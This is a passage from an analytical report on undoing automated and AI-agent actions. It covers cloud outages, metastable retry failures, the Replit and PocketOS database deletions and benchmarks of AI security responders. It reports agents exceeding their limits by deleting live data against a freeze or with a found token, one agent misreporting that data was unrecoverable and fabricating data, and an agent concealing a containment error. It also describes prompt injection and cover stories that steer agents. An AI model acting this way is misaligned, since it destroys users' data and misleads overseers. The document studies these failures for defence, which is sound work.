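1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began applying it to one address after another. It met unusual delays and had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of these to every address.
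3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's address for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the regional address was left empty.

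The next plan would normally have corrected the mistake, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state. No Enactor could apply any plan, so a person had to repair the system.

This fits the planning researchers' definition of undoability, which depends on the state the system is in. An Enactor can usually undo a bad update by applying a better plan. In this outage, the two Enactors had reached a state that none of their own actions could reverse. A rollback test that started from ordinary states would not have revealed the problem.

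### Twelve hours after the repair

Engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records within fifty minutes and restored them less than two hours later. The table gives Pacific time.

| Time | What happened | Time since the address emptied |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 p.m. | The regional address empties | – |
| 20 October, 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | 2 h 37 min |
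| 5:28 a.m. | AWS can again assign new virtual machines to all its physical servers | 5 h 40 min |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines receive their network settings at normal speed | 10 h 48 min |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends, by AWS's reckoning | 14 h 32 min |
| 21 October, 4:05 a.m. | Staff restore the last data-analysis clusters | 28 h 17 min |

Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but AWS could not reliably start new ones. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and must keep renewing it through checks that depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired, and a server without a lease cannot take new virtual machines.

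At 2:25 a.m. the management system began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this state as "congestive collapse". DynamoDB was already working again, so repairing its address again would not have helped. The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again 74 minutes later.

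The delay had also created a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines started without a working connection. The Network Load Balancer service regularly checks the machines behind customers' applications and stops sending traffic to any that fail. Healthy machines failed one check because their settings had not arrived, then passed the next, so the service kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered another automatic response that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned that response off, and the connection errors stopped.

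The service reversed each removal at the next successful check, but the number of removals and returns caused trouble. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way. Defender lacked a similar limit on total actions in Enriquez's test.

Automation also tried to replace machines when replacements were hard to get. It terminated some of the machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, while AWS was still having trouble launching new ones. In Redshift, the data-analysis service, it began replacing machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements got stuck halfway and left their clusters unusable. Replacing a machine is normally a safe repair, but only if a new machine is available, so an agent should check for one before it gives up the old machine.

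Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website until 1:25 a.m., and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. A company that relied on that website to reverse its own agent's changes could have been unable to do so for over an hour and a half.

### When removing the cause is not enough

A metastable failure is one that continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out a framework for such failures. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, overloads a system, and the overload starts a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded. A researcher, in a comparison published by the University of New Hampshire, likened this to a cereal box that a small jolt can knock over but that takes much more effort to stand up again.

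For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade to this kind of failure. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they found in public reports. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and many of those reports lack detail, so we cannot infer from the study how common these failures are overall.

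Operators often accept the risk because avoiding it is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which times out. The cache refills from the database's answers, so it stays empty.

The lease problem at AWS closely matches the definition, although AWS does not use the term. The backlog of network settings is a weaker match, because a backlog that keeps shrinking can still take hours to clear without any feedback loop.

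### The same load before and after

Suppose a company's sign-in service can handle 1,000 attempts a second, and programs send it 600 new requests a second. A program that gets no answer within a second tries again, at most twice. The service processes attempts in the order they arrive and cannot detect which ones the sender has already abandoned.

Normally, every request gets a prompt answer and nobody retries. Then a fault cuts the service's capacity to 300 requests a second for one minute. The queue grows until waits exceed a second, and each new request soon leads to three attempts, for a total of 1,800 a second. An engineer then repairs the fault completely.

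| Stage | New requests per second | Attempts per second, with retries | Capacity per second | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | Empty |
| During the fault, once retries build up | 600 | 1,800 | 300 | Grows by 1,500 a second |
| After the repair | 600 | 1,800 | 1,000 | Grows by 800 a second |
| After cutting new requests | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | Shrinks by 400 a second |
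| After the queue clears and normal load returns | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | Empty |

After the repair, the service has the same settings, capacity and number of new requests as it had before the fault, when it worked. It still fails because of the queue, which keeps it busy all the time with answers that arrive too late to be of use.

Huang and colleagues calculate a threshold below which a system recovers on its own once the trigger has gone. If retries are the only feedback, it is

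stable load = normal capacity / maximum number of attempts per request

Here that is 1,000 / 3, or about 333 new requests a second. At 600 a second, the service runs well until something disturbs it. If programs could retry without limit, no load would be safe.

Cutting new requests to 200 a second brings the service below the threshold. If engineers make the cut as soon as the one-minute fault ends, about 87,000 attempts are waiting, and the service can clear them in under four minutes. If they spend ten minutes deciding, the queue grows to about 567,000 and takes 24 minutes to clear. Raising capacity by half, to 1,500 a second, would not be enough, because 1,800 attempts are arriving each second.

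Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a similar service with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a normal load of 30. The service recovered from one surge, but another started a retry loop that continued after demand returned to normal. They consider cutting load a poor remedy because the underlying problem is how the service and its callers schedule work. In their model, having callers wait longer after each failed attempt prevents the collapse. Serving new requests before retries also prevents it, without the extra delay. Either rule would help the sign-in service too, but engineers would have to build it in before a failure.

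It is hard to judge by inspection whether a real service is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes models for predicting this, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules make such failures possible.

### What an agent should check after an undo

Restoring a system's configuration may not restore its behavior, which can also depend on its queues, the contents of its caches and which leases have expired. These reflect what has happened to the system since the configuration changed. If an agent had caused the fault in the sign-in service, it could restore every setting and confirm that they matched its saved copy. It would then record a full restoration even though hardly anyone could sign in.

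The agent should therefore check whether requests are being answered in time under normal load. If they are not, repeating the rollback will not help, and someone may need to cut the load. Cutting the load turns people away, so an organisation should decide in advance who may order it and which requests come first. During its outage, AWS held back Lambda's background work so that requests needing an immediate answer could get through.

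An agent's own repairs can also keep an outage going. Azure (2026), Microsoft's cloud business, reported an example from 29 September 2026. An update emptied some caches, and traffic to a service behind Azure's AI products rose to about 20 times its normal level. Copies of that service could no longer open connections to their database, so they failed their health checks, and automation restarted them. This left fewer copies to handle the traffic, and more of them failed. Engineers tried adding copies and computing power, without success. They then changed the health check to stop the restarts, and the service recovered within 18 minutes, but by then the outage had lasted over five and a half hours. Restarting one copy of a service is among the least harmful IT actions, so a reversibility label would probably have let the agent keep doing it.

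The evidence so far suggests that language-model agents struggle to diagnose such loops. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live systems. For one problem, the researchers set a hotel-booking application to give up on connections after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded its processors. On metastable failures like this one, the agents reliably found the problem in the application, but none identified both interacting causes. In one run, an agent found the shortage of resources but dismissed the application's part in the failure as a side effect.

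Across all the problems in the test, agents that misdiagnosed a failure still fixed it between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and conditions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and newer ones may well do better.

### When a security measure starts the outage

Undoing a change is sometimes enough to end an outage. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, caused an outage on 5 December 2025 while protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Its filter had to examine larger requests, which an internal testing tool did not support, so staff turned off the tool's rule with a killswitch, an emergency control for disabling faulty rules. They had used the killswitch successfully before, but never on a rule of this type. The change reached the whole network within seconds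 and exposed an old bug, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

Staff reversed the change, and a minute later all traffic was normal. The outage had lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare does not explain the quick recovery. Probably the faulty servers returned errors immediately, so no long queue formed, and staff could still send new settings to every server.

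An undo at Azure two months later went much worse. On 2 February 2026, an automated security job turned off anonymous access to cloud storage accounts. The job is meant to stop outsiders from reading files without signing in, but it also changed accounts that must allow anonymous access because new virtual machines download set-up programs from them. Azure (2026) blamed a data synchronisation problem. GitHub (2026), whose hosted automation runs on Azure's machines, traced the error further back, to a loss of monitoring data.

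Customers in many regions had trouble creating and managing virtual machines from 18:03 UTC. Engineers tested the inverse action, restoring anonymous access, and then applied it region by region. It worked, but jobs that had been blocked for hours all resumed at once and overloaded the service that lets cloud programs prove their identity, which began failing in East US at 00:08. Automatic retries added to the load, and Azure's routing sent some of the retries to West US, which was soon overloaded too.

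Engineers added capacity twice, but neither increase was enough. Shortly before 04:00 they began removing all traffic from the identity service to repair it, and from 04:25 they gradually restored it. Everything was working by 06:05. The undo had caused a second outage of almost six hours, nearly as long as the first.

### Releasing many computers at once

The Azure job was a preventive measure, not containment, since there was no attacker to stop. But it switched off access in many places at once, as a security agent might during a large attack, and restoring access carries a similar danger in both cases.

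Releasing one laptop or enabling one clerk's account adds almost no load. Even a few thousand staff accounts may be fairly safe to re-enable together, because people sign in at different times. Computers and service accounts are riskier, because the programs that use them may retry constantly and all succeed in the same minute. Ending everyone's sessions can also cause a surge, even though it undoes nothing, because everyone then has to sign in again.

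Suppose an agent wrongly isolates 5,000 laptops, and each sends 20 requests to the sign-in service in the first minute after its release. The service usually receives 600 requests a second and can handle 1,000. Releasing all the laptops at once adds about 1,670 requests a second, which is easily enough to start the retry loop. Releasing 1,000 a minute takes five minutes but adds only about 333 requests a second, for a total of 933, just within capacity. These figures are invented, and a real organisation would need to measure its own and leave a larger margin.

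Automatic expiry could cause the same surge, because computers isolated at the same time for a fixed period will also reconnect at the same time. Azure had a similar problem on 30 September 2026, when a temporary hold on updates to its network gateways expired and many updates resumed within a short period. Gateways restarted and requested their settings, overloading a control service that an earlier change had already slowed down. Pausing the updates did not fully solve the problem, and the outage ended only after engineers reversed the earlier change. Azure now plans to resume paused updates in stages.

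A security agent could do the same with isolated computers by adding a different random delay to each one's release. Releasing them in groups also improves security, because the agent can stop before reconnecting the rest if the first group turns out to be still infected.

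## AI agents that deleted production data and misjudged whether it could be recovered

The automation behind the Amazon and Azure outages followed fixed rules and made no predictions about recovery. A language-model agent can delete data without being asked to, and may be wrong when the user asks whether the data can be recovered. In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform told its user that a deletion was permanent, although a built-in rollback could reverse it. In April 2026 another agent assumed that a deletion would affect only test data, and wiped a company's live database along with the backups the company was relying on.

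### Replit and the rollback that worked

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. The investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. The app and the database were both inside Replit, according to a news account reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. It deleted the live database anyway, and SFist (2025) reports that it also fabricated reports and user data.

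The freeze was only an instruction and did not change the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from the live production system. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying this "should never be possible".

According to LatestLY, Lemkin said the agent told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Fortune describes a manual recovery by Lemkin, while the reposted account says that Replit recovered the data. Both could be true if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's software restored the data. It is unclear how long the recovery took.

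The agent's answer could easily have been checked against Replit's quick-start documentation, which, The Stack found, already said that a rollback would reverse database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made its answer up or did not know what recovery options existed. A user cannot tell which from the answer alone. The agent also overstated the damage. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it had "destroyed months of work", though the app was nine days old.

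If an agent wrongly reports that deleted data can't be recovered, the error can lead to permanent loss. The user may believe the agent, stop looking for a copy, and start rebuilding on the same storage, overwriting data that was still recoverable. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin "luckily" went against the agent's advice.

According to documentation quoted by The Stack, the rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, including the conversation with the agent. That conversation may be the best record of what the agent did and why, so a user should save a copy before rolling back.

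Masad promised to separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes restoring a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen point in time, up to seven days back on the Core plan. An agent that learned how recovery worked in 2025 could therefore choose the wrong method today. It needs to read the current documentation and know which database it is dealing with.

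### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, opens a chapter on isolating agents with a practitioner's report from that spring. An agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds, using credentials that also gave access to the backups. Jarmak does not name the company, but the details match an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for managing car rental bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

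On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.

To do so, the agent searched for a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume that held PocketOS's live data, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

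The agent had safety rules, and the one it later quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, would have allowed the deletion.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The guess was wrong, and the agent had not checked whether production used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. It also called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway was later able to reverse the loss.

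This reply is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it to be, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. A log of the agent's actions could show that it never opened the documentation, but not that it had "guessed".

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

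On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of the data back.

Some accounts still repeat the earlier version of the story, even though the data was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30 hours match how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post, rather than how long the data was missing. Jarmak's book, from August, still says that the backups could not be recovered, so people can evidently call a recoverable loss permanent too.

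### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane and Railway agree on the command, the token and the missing confirmation step, but disagree about how much choice Crane had over the token's permissions and what happened to the backups.

Crane says every Railway token can do everything, and that customers had asked for years for tokens with narrower powers. Railway replies that it already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that the token in this case had access to the whole account. It concedes that its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens Railway describes limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. A token limited to one project might still be able to delete that project's database.

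Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway says the command only made the backups "look unavailable" in its interface. It also says it keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. It does not say which copy it used for PocketOS, so it is hard to know whether the ordinary backups would have been enough.

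The distinction made little practical difference to Crane that weekend, because a backup that a customer can neither see nor restore is useless until someone at the provider finds it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

### A recovery that only the provider can perform

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer sent the same command. The customer explains in antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, that they meant to remove one of two conflicting volumes but deleted the wrong one, which held the production data. They asked for any copy, even a low-level snapshot from Railway's infrastructure. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through its website. The thread later closed automatically, with no sign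 that the customer recovered any data.

One customer was told that the deletion was permanent, but two weeks later another got everything back after the same command. There may have been a technical reason, and the wide discussion of Crane's post on X and Hacker News may also have helped. In either case, an agent about to send the command could not have predicted whether the data would be recovered.

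A recovery by the provider's staff should not count as the agent being able to undo its action. The recovery required access that the token did not give, and people willing to spend a weekend on it. The agent could neither start it nor find out how long it would take, so the agent lacked the undo authority that Waghmare and Sufi require. Lemkin, by contrast, could start his rollback himself. Provider recovery is more like insurance, and a customer can plan around it only if the provider commits to it in advance, with a time limit. Crane asks hosting companies to publish such commitments.

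Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and now delays the deletion of backups as well. These changes would very likely have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. But the 48 hours start when the volume is deleted, so if an agent deletes one on a Friday afternoon and nobody notices until Monday morning, the delay will already have ended.

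Customers also need to know how to use the window. In the summer of 2026 a Railway user reported, in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), that they had accidentally deleted a development volume. They reattached it while it was still inside the grace period, and Railway's tool listed it as "Ready". The listing also still showed a deletion date, and the user could not open the files. This is one report about test data, and the user may have missed a step. It is still a good reason to practise the restoration once before relying on it. (A later section covers ways to test a claimed undo.)

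### What the agent would have had to check

Before deleting the volume, the agent needed answers to four questions. It could have found most of them by reading.

| Question | Where to look | Answer at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the backups? | The host's documentation | With the volume; Railway says it also had copies elsewhere |
| Can the credential in use delete them? | The token's permissions and the effects of the delete command | Yes, at least as far as the customer could see |
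| How old is the newest copy that would survive? | The backup schedule and its log | Three months, among the copies PocketOS could restore itself |
| What has changed since then? | The dates on recent records | Three months of bookings and new customers |

The second question is the easiest to get wrong, because backups can look separate on a diagram even when one credential can access everything. Jarmak argues that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long they are kept. The agent may still need to see when the last backup ran and whether a test restore worked. A read-only monitoring page can show this, while a separate identity that the agent cannot use controls the backups.

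An agent that cannot delete a backup directly might still be able to do it by taking on an administrator's role or reading an administrator's stored token. At PocketOS, the agent was able to delete data because it found a credential in a file unrelated to its task. A list of an agent's permissions is therefore incomplete unless it covers every credential the agent can find.

Jarmak proposes testing the boundary directly. When the agent attempts a forbidden write with its ordinary identity, the system must refuse. When the agent has temporary extra rights, the one approved action must succeed and neighbouring destructive actions must still fail. Running the test on a disposable backup would be wise, in case the system doesn't refuse. Jarmak admits that the evidence for separating backups this way is practitioners' anecdotes, with no controlled comparison. That matters less than usual here,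 because any organisation can check directly whether its agent's credential can delete its backups.

The age of the backup determines how much is lost:

records lost ≈ records added per day × age of the backup in days

A rental firm that takes 50 a day would lose at most about 50 bookings if it restored a daily backup, and about 4,500 if it restored one that was 90 days old. Recovery also depends on how long the host keeps each copy. Railway's *Backups* lists six days for daily copies, 27 for weekly ones and 89 for monthly ones. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily copy contains the corruption, and the firm has to go back to a weekly or monthly one.

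The formula counts only missing records, but an old copy can also conflict with systems that kept running. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database while Stripe, its payment processor, kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The recovered data probably shortened the clean-up, but its records would have stopped at Friday afternoon, so someone still had to merge in whatever the rental firms had entered over the weekend.

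If an agent cannot answer the four questions, it should ask a person or choose something milder, such as disconnecting the volume and keeping it for a week, which would use a little storage. Some newer IT agents have built-in undo mechanisms, described in a later section.

### What the October 2026 practices cover

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. It is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal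 government's most detailed security guidance for the closed environments in which developers test models.

The PocketOS deletion would probably meet the document's definition of a control incident, because the agent took a significant action that exceeded its task and that neither its operator nor an attacker had asked for. Several of the preparations the agencies recommend would have helped. They advise limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and building ways to stop it quickly. They also list, as established good practice, drills of recovery plans and "clean recovery baselines", presumably known-good copies to restore from.

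The only practice in the Recover stage is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. Containment here means keeping the agent within its limits, not stopping an outside attacker. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists all ten practices, and none is about restoring deleted data. The agencies say the document builds on NIST's existing frameworks, so they may expect readers to find guidance on ordinary data recovery there.

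Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include steps for organisations to set up channels for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them. A rental firm could have used these channels to learn on that Saturday morning why its bookings had vanished, but it would still have needed a surviving copy to recover them.

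## How often AI responders contain the wrong target in tests

The agent at PocketOS guessed wrong about one volume. Security agents make similar guesses many times a day, and the more often they are wrong, the more important a reliable undo becomes. Defender disables 20,000 accounts a month. If one in eight of those actions were wrong, the rate in a simulation described below, an undo that failed one time in ten would leave 250 people locked out each month. At the precision that Microsoft reports, the same undo would leave at most 20 locked out.

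Microsoft's figure describes a trained detector at work in real companies. For language-model agents, the evidence comes mostly from simulations.

### Wrong targets in OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests how language models respond to simulated security incidents, called episodes. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to copy it out. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate hosts, block domains, reset users and file a report, while the attacker keeps advancing. Its containment score depends only on actions it carries out, not on those it merely recommends.

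Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each, and they contained at least one wrong target in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. The rate is per episode, not per action, so if an agent isolates the right host, resets the right user and then blocks one harmless domain, the whole episode counts as wrong.

Barnes later added four more models. The table uses the 19 February 2026 results from *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The table's last column is calculated from the ratio of wrong to right actions given there.

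| Model | Episodes with any containment, of 40 | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong share of all containment actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 (97.5%) | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 (92.5%) | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 31% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 (65%) | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 (60%) | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 (57.5%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (45%) | 31% |
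| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 (45%) | 41% |

Every episode includes a real attack, and the models usually contained the right target as well as the wrong one. The post's description of these as episodes the models "should have left alone" is therefore misleading.

Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 episodes, and the attacker copied out data in all of them. These episodes help make it look like one of the two most careful models. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it hit a wrong target 18 times (72%), which is no better than DeepSeek's 70%. OpenSec does not penalise missed containment, so a model that never acted would have a perfect record on wrong targets.

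When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong target, it tended to isolate the machine the attacker might move to next or block harmless billing and HR domains. It took 62.5% of its containment actions without first looking up any trusted evidence about the target. Blocking the HR portal on pay day could affect a whole company the way disabling one account affected the payroll clerk.

Attackers can also cause such mistakes on purpose. Every episode contains a prompt injection, which is text that the attacker plants in an email or log to steer the agent. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions seldom worked. Fake security advisories and forged log entries worked better. In 45% of episodes, Opus 4.6 took an action that used a detail, such as a domain name, from one of these fakes. Enriquez got a similar result from Defender by arranging evidence for it to find.

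These percentages are rough. With 40 episodes, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 points. A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 gives higher rates for the original four models, from 72% to 97%, so the details of the test seem to matter about as much as the choice of model. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 also ran without a separate reasoning step, which may have made them act more hastily than they would in real use.

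All eight models have since been superseded, and the newer tests do not measure how often models contain the wrong target. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 newer models the disk of a compromised machine and asked for reports and a repair plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found every problem and planned every fix on any of the ten machines. The agents did not carry out their plans, so the test shows only how much they missed.

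OpenSec doesn't show how agents behave when there is no attack. An agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms, within the 70–80% range that the paper gives for human analysts. If that agent acted on every alarm it failed to reject, it would act on more than a quarter of false alarms. A human analyst who did the same might do little better, which matters because OpenSec has no human results for comparison.

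### Human review against automatic containment

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human and automatic responses in a simulated company of 200 people. The simulation included 73 attacks and innocent activity that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. A language model judged each alert and output a confidence score from 0 to 1.

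Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the account, machine or service if the model classified the alert as malicious with confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model classified as benign and sent the rest to a person.

| | Human review of every alert | Automatic containment at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
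| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy saved analysts a lot of work but contained 15 fewer attacks because the model closed some alerts about real attacks. The medians are also less comparable than they look because they describe different sets of attacks, and the 17 may have been the easy ones.

Automatic containment took 16 actions a day, of which two hit innocent activity. With a stricter confidence threshold of 0.95, it took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. The wrongful share therefore fell only from about 13% to 9%. If the model's confidence were reliable, no more than 5% of these actions should have been wrong.

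Canale measured this reliability with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the actual outcome. A score of zero is perfect, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Google's Gemini 4 scored 0.18. The smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite scored 0.25, no better than always answering "50%". An organisation that sets its limit at "95% confident" should first check how often the agent is right when it reports that confidence.

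The simulated company also faced about 49 attacks a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real one would. This makes the agent look more accurate than it would be in practice. If attacks were a hundred times rarer but innocent look-alikes were just as common, and the agent responded to each kind as before, it would take 0.14 correct actions a day and still take two wrongful ones. About 93% of its actions would then be mistakes.

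Attackers can also push the errors in the other direction, by getting a model to close cases. In a separate experiment, an attacker wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, saw only the model's verdict, and tried again. One cover story gave a program a name that made it seem part of an authorised debugging session, complete with a ticket number. Excluding cases it had already closed without a cover story, flash-lite closed 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 did better, closing 17% after one attempt and no more after four.

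Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. Low potential damage seems the more dependable condition, because these models judge their own confidence poorly.

### An objection that changed nothing

A second agent that checks the first might catch a wrong target. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate information and instructions worked together. In one run, a lead agent told an analyst agent that it had contained a host called vpn-gw-1. The analyst's records placed the attack on vpn-gw-2 and showed only a routine certificate renewal on vpn-gw-1.

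The analyst pointed this out and asked the lead to contain vpn-gw-2. The lead replied, "I cannot authorize changing the lead desk's containment target", and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own report. The analyst did so but still entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained host. Anyone who read only that field would have had no reason to look at vpn-gw-2.

The lead was playing a "covering" role, in which an agent has private instructions to conceal part of what happened, so the transcript is not evidence of how often agents pick the wrong host by accident. It does show that a correct objection may achieve nothing if the objecting agent cannot stop the action. An organisation that uses one agent to check another should make the system hold the containment order until the two agree or a person decides.

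If a responder contained the wrong host, vpn-gw-1, in a real incident, the people who depended on it would lose service while the intruder kept working on vpn-gw-2. Releasing vpn-gw-1 would restore their service but would not stop the intruder.

### How sure an agent should be

An agent that is often wrong can still be worth using if its mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *B* the net benefit of containing a real attack, and *C* the cost of a wrongful action. Acting is better than doing nothing if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

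*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The cost of a mistake depends on the undo:

*C* = hourly cost × time to restore + residue

Residue here includes harm done before anyone noticed the mistake, such as the clerk's missed deadline. The figures below are invented, and all assume that the interruption costs $5,000 an hour.

| Situation | *B* | *C* | Act if *p* exceeds |
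|---|---|---|---|
| One hour to restore, no residue | $200,000 | $5,000 | 2.4% |
| Six hours to restore, $50,000 of residue | $200,000 | $80,000 | 28.6% |
| The same, but containment alerts an attacker who has another way in | $60,000 | $80,000 | 57.1% |

The alert, the attack and the inverse action could all be identical in the first two rows, but the threshold is about twelve times higher in the second because undoing the action takes longer and leaves more of its effects in place. A "reversible" label that records only whether an inverse action exists would be the same for both rows.

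The third row shows how a tip-off reduces *B*. If a tip-off would do more harm than the containment prevents, *B* is negative and the agent should not contain the target, no matter how sure the agent is.

In the version of Canale's company with rarer attacks, about 7% of the agent's actions would hit a real attack. That rate would justify acting on a typical alert in the first row but not in the second. A particular alert may be more or less likely than this average to be a real attack, and the agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for that probability.

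The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the usual alternative is to ask an analyst. If the analyst would contain the attack 20 minutes later, the agent's action is worth only the harm it prevents in those 20 minutes. If that harm is $20,000, the threshold rises to 20% when a mistake costs $5,000 and to 80% when it costs $80,000. These figures leave out the cost of the analyst's time and the chance that the analyst is wrong, but they suggest that automatic containment makes most sense against fast attacks, such as ransomware, or when nobody is on shift.

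The threshold also changes from one action to the next. In Enriquez's test, disabling the first of 18 accounts would have been fairly cheap to reverse, because administrators could still sign in. If disabling the last working administrator's account led to a two-week recovery, as long as the one at CIAOPS, 336 hours at $5,000 an hour would cost $1.68 million and the threshold would be 89%. An agent that calculates the cost once and applies it to every account will set the threshold much too low for the last one.

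### What the simulations leave out

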